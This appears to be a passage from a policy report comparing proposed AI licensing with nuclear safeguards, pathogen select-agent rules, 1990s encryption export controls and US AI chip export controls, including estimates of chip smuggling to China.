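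In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group abroad revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building one in secret did not in itself break them. But Iran had also broken the rules by experimenting with undeclared uranium. In 2003 inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a Tehran workshop, even though Iran had recently renovated it. That year the IAEA reported that Iran had worked on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for 18 years.

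Iran agreed to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, then announced in 2007 that it would stop doing so. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop this duty on its own. In September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site. Iran had probably learned of this surveillance before it wrote, so its letter is weak evidence that states report themselves voluntarily.

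South Africa built six nuclear bombs and began a seventh, then dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. When it joined, it declared its uranium without explaining what much of it had been for. Soviet and American satellites had spotted a suspected test site in 1977, but the outside world had no proof of the arsenal until President F. W. de Klerk disclosed it in March 1993. He then let inspectors visit the sites and study years of production records, which they compared with the remaining uranium. South Africa risked little by disclosing the programme, because it had not belonged to the treaty when it built the bombs and no longer had any to give up.

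Accounting has also exposed a state's false declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA samples indicated several operations, so North Korea might have extracted more plutonium than it declared. It refused the special inspection that the IAEA requested and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors were able to detect the discrepancy because they had access to the plant where the plutonium came from.

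These cases cannot show how often concealment fails, because programmes that nobody has discovered are missing from the record.

### Did the 1981 strike drive Iraq's programme into hiding?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha that was close to starting up. Israel argued that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the American task in 1991 easier.

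Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Using Iraqi sources, she found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the strike but had no real weapons programme. The attack gave Saddam Hussein a reason to start one. It also pushed his scientists from plutonium to enrichment, which was slower and harder for them but easier to hide. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

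Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said Iraq's nuclear weapons programme grew from 400 staff before the strike on Osirak to 7,000 after it. His figures may be unreliable, since some of his other claims about Iraq's weapons were. The American political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to make plutonium in it.

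Defenders of the strike can reply that Iraq could have expelled the French and the inspectors once it had enough plutonium, and that a working reactor might have given it a bomb before 1991. Nobody can test this. The evidence that the strike accelerated a secret programme is fairly good, because it comes from people who worked on the programme. It is much less certain whether Iraq would have got a bomb sooner without the strike.

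### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

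In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of Iranian highly enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) adds that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are unknown. The smaller stock is enriched to as much as 60%, and at that level would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

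These numbers are old. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains that the 440.9 kg is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and that a failure to verify the uranium is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. The IAEA has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements, so inspectors would now have to find and measure the stock again.

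Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has still not allowed an inspection. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

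Iran says it cannot discuss normal inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. A US offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work worsened the dispute, because Iran suggested the money might tempt inspectors to spy. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

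Iran may be using the threat of attack as an excuse, but a state that expects its enemies to bomb what it declares has a reason to declare less, even if it is not building a weapon.

### Undercover tests of American licensing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials several times by posing as a buyer. In 2007 it applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence for a fake company. The NRC granted it within four weeks, and the investigators hardly had to leave their office, according to Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007). They then altered the licence and arranged to buy more material than the original allowed. The GAO also applied to one of the states, but withdrew when officials there said they would visit the company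 first. The NRC suspended its licensing programme while it decided what to change.

The NRC and the states then began visiting unknown applicants. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies and rented an empty space for each, without trying to make it look like a working business. In two cases, the visiting official's questions led the regulator to refuse the licence. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and they got the licence. White (2016), a senior health physicist at the NRC, stressed that only one of the three attempts had succeeded, but acknowledged that the investigators had altered that licence and placed orders that could have brought them double the permitted quantity.

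In the most recent test, for GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used a forged licence instead of obtaining a genuine one. They sent it to two American vendors, and both shipped radioactive material. The investigators refused delivery, so it went back safely. According to the NRC, they had used five shell companies in four states.

Regulators sort radioactive sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities must check a buyer's licence with the licensing authority or its database, but sellers of category 3 quantities may rely on a copy of the licence. The investigators exploited this weaker check to buy two category 3 quantities, and showed that a buyer might reach category 2 by combining such purchases. The FRONTIER Act's rules on fine-tuning and affiliated companies are meant to close similar gaps for AI.

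One foreign seller did more than the rules required. It phoned a state regulator to ask whether the licence was genuine, although it stood to lose the sale. The call revealed that the licence was forged, and the regulator alerted the FBI.

The NRC's staff proposed making such checks compulsory for category 3, but the proposal failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split two to two. They had split the same way in 2009, defeating a plan to track these sources nationally. As of March 2026, both recommendations from the 2022 investigation remained open, according to GAO, though the NRC planned to resume testing security features such as QR codes on its documents.

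The NRC and the GAO disagree about how dangerous these sources are. When the NRC sets security rules for them, it considers deaths and injuries caused directly by radiation, which a dirty bomb made with a category 3 source is unlikely to cause. The GAO also counts deaths during evacuation and the cost of cleaning up. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million.

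A handful of tests is too few to estimate a failure rate for more than 17,000 licences, but they do show that a visit by a sceptical official and a call to the licensing authority worked as checks. A cloud company required to see a customer's AI training licence could likewise call the licensing authority before renting out its chips.

### Sources that nobody wants

Some holders abandon radioactive material because it is expensive to dispose of. A hospital or factory may have to pay a specialist to collect an old source, transport it in heavy shielding and store it for decades. The source no longer earns anything, and a failing business may not have the money.

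The best-known example of what can happen when a licensed source is abandoned is the 1987 accident in Goiânia, in central Brazil. A private radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building around the end of 1985 and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. Its licence required it to notify the authority, but it did not. In September 1987 two men looking for scrap metal removed the source and sold it to a junkyard, where people opened it and passed around the glowing blue powder. Four people died. Officials checked about 112,000 residents and found contamination on or in 249 of them. A legal dispute over the building had helped to keep the machine there, so the cost of disposal was not the only reason it stayed. The authority had licensed the clinic but did not know that it had left a dangerous source in an empty building.

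In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its standard penalties for abandoning or losing a radioactive source at roughly three times the average cost of disposing of it properly. At that level, a holder who cares only about money saves by abandoning the source if the chance of being caught is below one in three. European rules since 2003 have instead required holders of the most dangerous sources to provide for the sources' eventual disposal before they get permission to use them.

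Deleting a model costs almost nothing, so AI companies don't face this bill. But a failed start-up could similarly leave nobody responsible for the servers that hold its model's weights. A licence could name in advance who must secure or delete them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In 2023, Sam Altman and Gary Marcus both proposed an AI body modelled on the IAEA. That year, after a closer look at the record of arms control, Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, checking agreements on large-scale AI development need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation includes ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could quickly extend.

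Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, rejected the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They argued that nuclear safeguards depend on well-defined, measurable materials, and that AI has no equivalent. The falling cost of AI models, which Narayanan and Kapoor point out, also weakens the comparison. Uranium enrichment has become cheaper too, but it still needs uranium and a plant.

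Both sides are partly right, because they are comparing nuclear material with different parts of AI. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. Where a plant handles separate, countable items, the IAEA expects all the material to be accounted for and investigates any gap. A data centre's chips are such items, so an inspector who counts 9,990 instead of 10,000 knows that ten are missing.

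Material accounting can show that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a plant, but it would not detect the copying of a model's weights, because the company would still have the original.

AI training also leaves weaker physical traces than nuclear work. Uranium particles revealed nuclear work in a Tehran workshop even after Iran had renovated it, whereas a training run leaves nothing comparable once the records are gone. An undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself because the material has few civilian uses, but ordinary businesses use the same AI chips, and often the same models, that would worry a regulator.

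The nuclear bargain could carry over to some AI rules. The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues lets owners of declared chips keep using them for permitted work, much as states keep their declared uranium. The Sanders-Casar bill offers far less to a company that already holds a banned model. Governments also have less to offer leading AI developers than nuclear suppliers had to offer most states in the 1970s, because the developers already have the technology. Access to new chips is probably the closest substitute governments could offer.

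The IAEA's experience with Iraq supports Baker's advice to build an inspection system early. The agency already had inspectors, agreements and laboratories when Iraq's programme came to light, and it still took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. A government that starts from nothing after a hidden AI project is discovered would probably take longer, and algorithms and chips would keep improving in the meantime.

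## Pathogens and encryption: controls on things that can be copied

A laboratory can grow a large amount of anthrax from a tiny sample, and anyone can copy an encryption program in seconds. Model weights are more like these than like uranium, because a person can take a copy and leave the original in place. The United States made it a crime to hold certain pathogens without registering them. It also required licences to export strong encryption in the 1990s, when free versions were already spreading abroad.

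### The select-agent rules

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria. No law prohibited him from having them, so he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Morse worked on that response at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. From April 1997 laboratories had to register if they sent or received a select agent, but not if they only kept one.

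Anthrax spores sent in letters killed five people in autumn 2001. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had sent or received it since 1997.

Congress then began to regulate possession. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent without a reasonable peaceful purpose, such as research. It also barred some people from having select agents, including convicted felons and most visitors from countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required other holders to register and allowed inspections. It gave people who already had select agents 90 days to notify the government. Possessing one without registration now carries up to five years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's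 *§175b Possession by Restricted Persons*.

Registered laboratories must keep inventories and limit access to people who need it. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that each person must complete a form and provide fingerprints, which the laboratory's responsible official sends to the FBI for a security check. According to *Trimming tiers*, the list of regulated agents grew to 79 by 2008, and officials later cut it to 66. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the list also covers synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, so a laboratory cannot avoid the rules by making the virus from scratch.

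Inventories are less useful for bacteria than for plutonium, because a count of vials does not show whether someone has grown more elsewhere. They also cannot stop a person with lawful access from misusing it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax mailed in 2001 came from a federal laboratory and that a scientist there had sent it. The government later set stricter rules for 13 of the most dangerous agents. Laboratories must assess whether people are suitable to work with these agents, before and after granting access, and train staff every year to recognise insider threats.

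Registered laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010. They filed 88 reports of losses, but investigators confirmed only one, a sample that went missing in the post. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded no thefts in 2024, and it attributed eight of that year's nine reported losses to record-keeping. These figures suggest that registered laboratories rarely lose samples, but they don't cover unregistered collections.

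### Destroying samples or keeping them

A scientist who doesn't want to register can destroy the samples, secretly keep them or move to another field. Destroying the samples and changing fields are lawful, though society may lose useful research. Only secret possession leaves a dangerous pathogen outside the authority's control.

Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax in October 2001, after news reports wrongly traced the strain in the anthrax letters to its laboratories. Staff had found more than 100 tubes, some from a collection begun in 1928. Iowa State Daily's *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state* (2002) reports that guarding them around the clock, as government offices were going to require, would have cost $30,000 a month. The FBI, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture agreed that the university could destroy them, and the dean said a national repository already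 had the genetic material. The expected cost of security influenced the decision, but the PATRIOT Act did not cause it, because staff sterilised the tubes on 11 October, two weeks before the Act became law.

Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist at the University of Nebraska, faced a similar choice when the government listed a bacterium she studied. She could not get the money for the required security, so she destroyed her cultures. A government laboratory had duplicates, but she knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples. KUNC's *Curbs on pathogens pose dilemma for scientists* (2011) also describes a survey of microbiologists by Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall that found 13 cases of destruction. Imperiale said the survey could not show what share of all samples scientists had destroyed.

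The CDC responded that it helped scientists transfer samples to registered laboratories and often paid for shipping. Casadevall answered that busy doctors and researchers lacked time for the paperwork. Hospitals have only seven days after a patient's care ends to transfer or destroy an infected specimen, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*. Morse adds that some collections might have disappeared anyway for lack of funding.

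Evidence about secret possession is much scarcer. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax-infected tissue after his professor told him to clear out a freezer. He thought this meant saving anything useful, but the professor assumed he had destroyed everything. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that prosecutors charged him in 2002 with unjustified possession, although his supervisors said keeping such specimens was normal in his field. He avoided a trial by agreeing to community service.

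Samples can also go undeclared because nobody remembers them. In 2014 workers clearing a government storeroom in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Smallpox is supposed to exist in only two laboratories in the world, yet these vials had stayed undeclared through more than a decade of registration.

### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told his laboratory's safety officer that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. A terrorism alert followed, according to *Infectious diseases expert sentenced to prison and fined* (Tanne, 2004). Butler then told the FBI he had accidentally destroyed the vials. *Report of missing plague specimens in Texas was false alarm* (CIDRAP News, 2003) reports that officers arrested him that week on a charge of giving false information.

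The first indictment had 15 counts, most of them about the plague samples. Prosecutors later added 54 more, including fraud charges over Butler's research contracts. According to the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Butler* (2005), a jury convicted him on 47 of the 69 counts, 44 concerning contracts and three concerning a shipment of plague bacteria to Tanzania, where he had collected them. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most other plague charges, and did not convict him of unlawful possession.

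Sentencing guidelines called for at least six and a half years in prison, but the judge gave Butler two. One reason was that the government would "in all likelihood" have granted him permission for the Tanzanian shipment if he had applied, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Excerpt from Sentencing Hearing* (2004). The appeals court upheld the convictions, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Miller reports in *Supreme Court won't hear Butler case* that Butler served 19 months of his sentence before moving to a halfway house.

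The university had begun investigating Butler's contracts months before he reported the vials missing, and four days before his report it told him it would investigate further. He was therefore not simply an honest scientist punished for reporting a loss, but other researchers could still see that reporting missing vials might bring in the FBI and lead to charges about something else. A lower penalty for self-reporting would not have helped Butler with the fraud charges, which accounted for most of his convictions.

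Morse cites a survey in which many researchers worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. He notes that this fear could undermine the rules. But 93.4% of the researchers agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

### Effects on research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for signs that scientists were leaving the field. It compared American papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the rules do not cover, as a control. It counted papers, authors, new entrants and collaborations between institutions, and used funding databases to estimate how many papers each million dollars produced.

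| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The control organism also became more expensive to study, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the control's increase leaves an increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Morse points out that the remaining increase may also have other causes. The government greatly increased research funding after the attacks, and the study did not separate cheap laboratory work from expensive animal experiments in high-security facilities.

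The numbers of papers, authors and institutions all grew after 2002, so the rules did not drive scientists out overall. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Some of those who left were probably graduate students who moved on after finishing their degrees. New funding may also have attracted enough people to hide the departure of others.

The evidence on international collaboration is mixed too. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues after 2002. They wrote fewer joint papers on anthrax, but the decline occurred only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The rules mainly restrict work with live bacteria, so they do not obviously explain the decline.

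In *Microbial Threat Lists* (2010), Casadevall and Relman suggest that scientists also choose easier subjects within a field. Anthrax is dangerous because of its toxins and the capsule that protects the bacterium. Scientists can study the toxins in a weakened strain that is exempt from the rules, but strains with a capsule are regulated. A search of medical papers found 1,049 on the toxins and 171 on the capsule. Casadevall and Relman mainly blame the rules, but they do not compare the ratio before and after 2002. Toxins may also attract more research because they have possible medical uses.

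### Export licences for encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so a 56-bit key takes far more work to guess.

In the early 1990s the United States classed most encryption software as a munition. Americans could use any key length at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export strong encryption. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. At the end of 1996 the Commerce Department, which now also licenses exports of AI chips, took over commercial encryption. It let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the government recover the keys.

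In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) recommends similar public limits for AI. She notes that published key lengths let companies work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An expert can usually check a product's key length, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights alone how much computation went into training it. De Mooy treats training compute as a way to choose models for review, not as a measure of their risk.

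The encryption limits also became outdated quickly, as cheaper computing made the permitted products less useful. In 1995 a French student used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. In 1997 a student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

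### PGP and the Bernstein case

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. The Senate was then considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann feared that the bill would lead to restrictions on strong encryption, so he hurried to distribute PGP first. Others posted it online, and it soon spread abroad.

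Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then PGP was already on computers abroad, and prosecuting him could not have removed it.

The export rules treated printed code differently from electronic code. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but that a disk with the same code was a munition. MIT Press published PGP's code as a book the next year. In 1997 volunteers in Europe openly scanned printed copies of a later version to reconstruct the program.

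Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so he sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The panel objected that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and barred judges from reviewing refusals.

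The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the remaining dispute in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against research like Bernstein's. The case therefore set no binding precedent on whether code is speech.

### Weaker products and foreign competitors

American software companies mostly complied with the encryption export rules by selling weaker products abroad. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere. Lotus exported a product with 64-bit keys but gave the US government 24 of the bits, so the government had to guess only the other 40. These weaker products created lasting problems, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using encryption weak enough to meet the old export limits.

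Foreign programmers supplied stronger products. Eric Young, an Australian, helped write a free encryption library that American export rules did not cover. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of the products used strong encryption. That year RSA Data Security, an American company, opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption abroad.

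Companies had little reason to hide this activity. Selling a weaker version was legal, and customers who wanted strong encryption needed to know which products had it. An AI company has a similar reason to advertise a model it sells, but not one it uses only internally.

In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any key length to most countries after a single review. Authors could publish source code online without a licence if they notified the government. Foreign competition, industry pressure and lawsuits such as Bernstein's had weakened the case for the old rules. Supporters could argue that the rules had given intelligence agencies several extra years, since many people abroad used the weaker American products that came with their computers.

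### Closed and open weights

The select-agent rules offer a better model for closed weights than for open ones. A developer that keeps its weights private can vet its staff, restrict access and record who uses the files. An authority can make these measures conditions of a licence and inspect them.

This protection is strongest when nobody can get the same thing elsewhere. Casadevall and Relman think the select-agent list makes an important contribution to security for smallpox, which no longer occurs in nature, but helps less with anthrax, which people can still find in animals. Closed weights are harder to obtain at first, but Anderljung and colleagues estimate that another developer will commonly match a new model within one to two years, which guarding the original weights cannot prevent.

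Open weights are more like PGP. A government can stop companies from selling services based on a published model, but it cannot recall every copy. If it makes possession a crime, law-abiding researchers will probably delete their copies, as some microbiologists destroyed their cultures. This would reduce safety research on the model without making the model much harder for others to find.

The prospect of a ban could also lead developers to publish. Zimmermann released PGP early because he feared restrictions, and an AI developer that expected possession to become an offence might likewise publish its weights while doing so was still legal. Requiring a licence for release before debating a ban on possession would reduce this risk.

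## AI chip export licences and smuggling

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most powerful AI chips to China. These rules are the largest case so far of licensing an input to AI rather than AI itself. Some companies responded in mostly legal ways, by redesigning their chips or renting computing power in other countries, while others used smugglers.

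### What needs a licence

According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the first rule also covered chips that foreign companies made with American technology, and it set two fixed performance thresholds. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both, one for calculating speed and the other for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, slowed the connections on its best chips, left their calculating speed almost unchanged and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

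In October 2023 the department dropped the connection limit and began judging chips by performance density, which is roughly their computing performance relative to their size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that sellers also had to notify the government before exporting some weaker chips. The department extended licensing to 43 countries because intermediaries there might pass chips on to China.

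Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below the new limits. The government scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800. Exporters of a chip as dense as the H20 had to notify the government if it scored at least 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. The H20 was slow at training models, but it read its memory faster than an H100, which made it useful for running finished ones. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI, before the department required a licence for them in April 2025.

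The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to anywhere in the world. It made exceptions for close allies and small orders, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026.

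The Trump administration has also loosened the controls. Until January 2026 it normally refused licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it now considers each application separately, but the exporter must have the chips tested in the United States, check who will use them and show that American customers have enough supply. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

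### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without bringing them to China. Data centres in Southeast Asia buy Nvidia chips and rent the computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home.

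The Institute for Progress, a think tank, believes remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive AI chips anywhere in the world, including through foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But when the administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some Chinese companies may have concluded that their overseas subsidiaries could buy chips freely, Quartz (2026) reports. A year later, guidance from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. Such confusion makes it harder to tell deliberate evasion from a mistake.

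The department extended licensing to remote access on 16 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, about 750 H100s would take just over a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the American one.

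The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones. A Chinese company could lawfully rent smaller amounts from unconnected data centres, but would struggle to combine them for a single training run. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Even installed chips can need new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to different customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

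Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, since the operator knows its customer and can cut off access. If the new rule makes renting too difficult, some Chinese companies may rent under other customers' names or buy smuggled chips instead. The department will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so how difficult renting becomes depends partly on how many it approves.

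### Estimates of smuggled chips

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled chips into China in 2023. The policy analyst Gregory Allen later told a House committee that industry sources had told him large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from cases reported in the press, using ranges for the number of sellers and how much each sold. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist consider these data patchy and probably unreliable.

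The sellers could advertise because selling controlled chips is not illegal in China. Smugglers have to hide the export but not the later sale, so researchers can observe part of the market.

Later estimates measure computing power in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
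| Epoch AI, from exports | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used parts of their model for its estimate based on sales in China.

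Epoch AI based its estimate from exports on the alleged cases, discounting those with weak evidence and allowing for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of smuggling is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The alleged cases amount to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Without the discount for weak evidence, this would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling is discovered, or 2.8 million if only 10% is. Two unproved cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the data-centre company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the 282,000.

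Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about 3% of the world's. It is also three times the computing power of all the H20s China had imported before the April 2025 licence requirement. ChinaTalk, which unlike Epoch AI counts computing power rented from Western companies, puts China's total higher, at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips would be about a quarter of that total. A separate estimate based on demand put China's total at 2.8 million.

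An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If the chips licensed by May 2026 had shipped, the legal trade would therefore have supplied more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

Trade and procurement documents confirm much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. It considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents named.

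### What prosecutors allege and what they have proved

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint government statement reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The main cases of 2025 and 2026 include the following.

| Case | Announced | Allegation | Position when announced |
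|---|---|---|---|
| Florida front company | November 2025 | Hundreds of Nvidia chips sent to China | Four people charged |
| Houston network | December 2025 | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips smuggled or nearly smuggled | One guilty plea, two other men accused |
| Super Micro servers | March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers diverted to China | Three people charged |
| Conspiracy by three men | March 2026 | A plan to send China chips worth $170 million | Three people charged |
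| Earthmade Computer | October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers sent to China | The company's owner charged |

Details of the first two cases come from Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* and Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. The $170 million case appears in the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Only the Houston case already included a guilty plea when prosecutors announced it. Epoch AI's count includes 1,776 chips from that plea deal that are believed to have reached China, about 0.3% of its median estimate of all smuggling.

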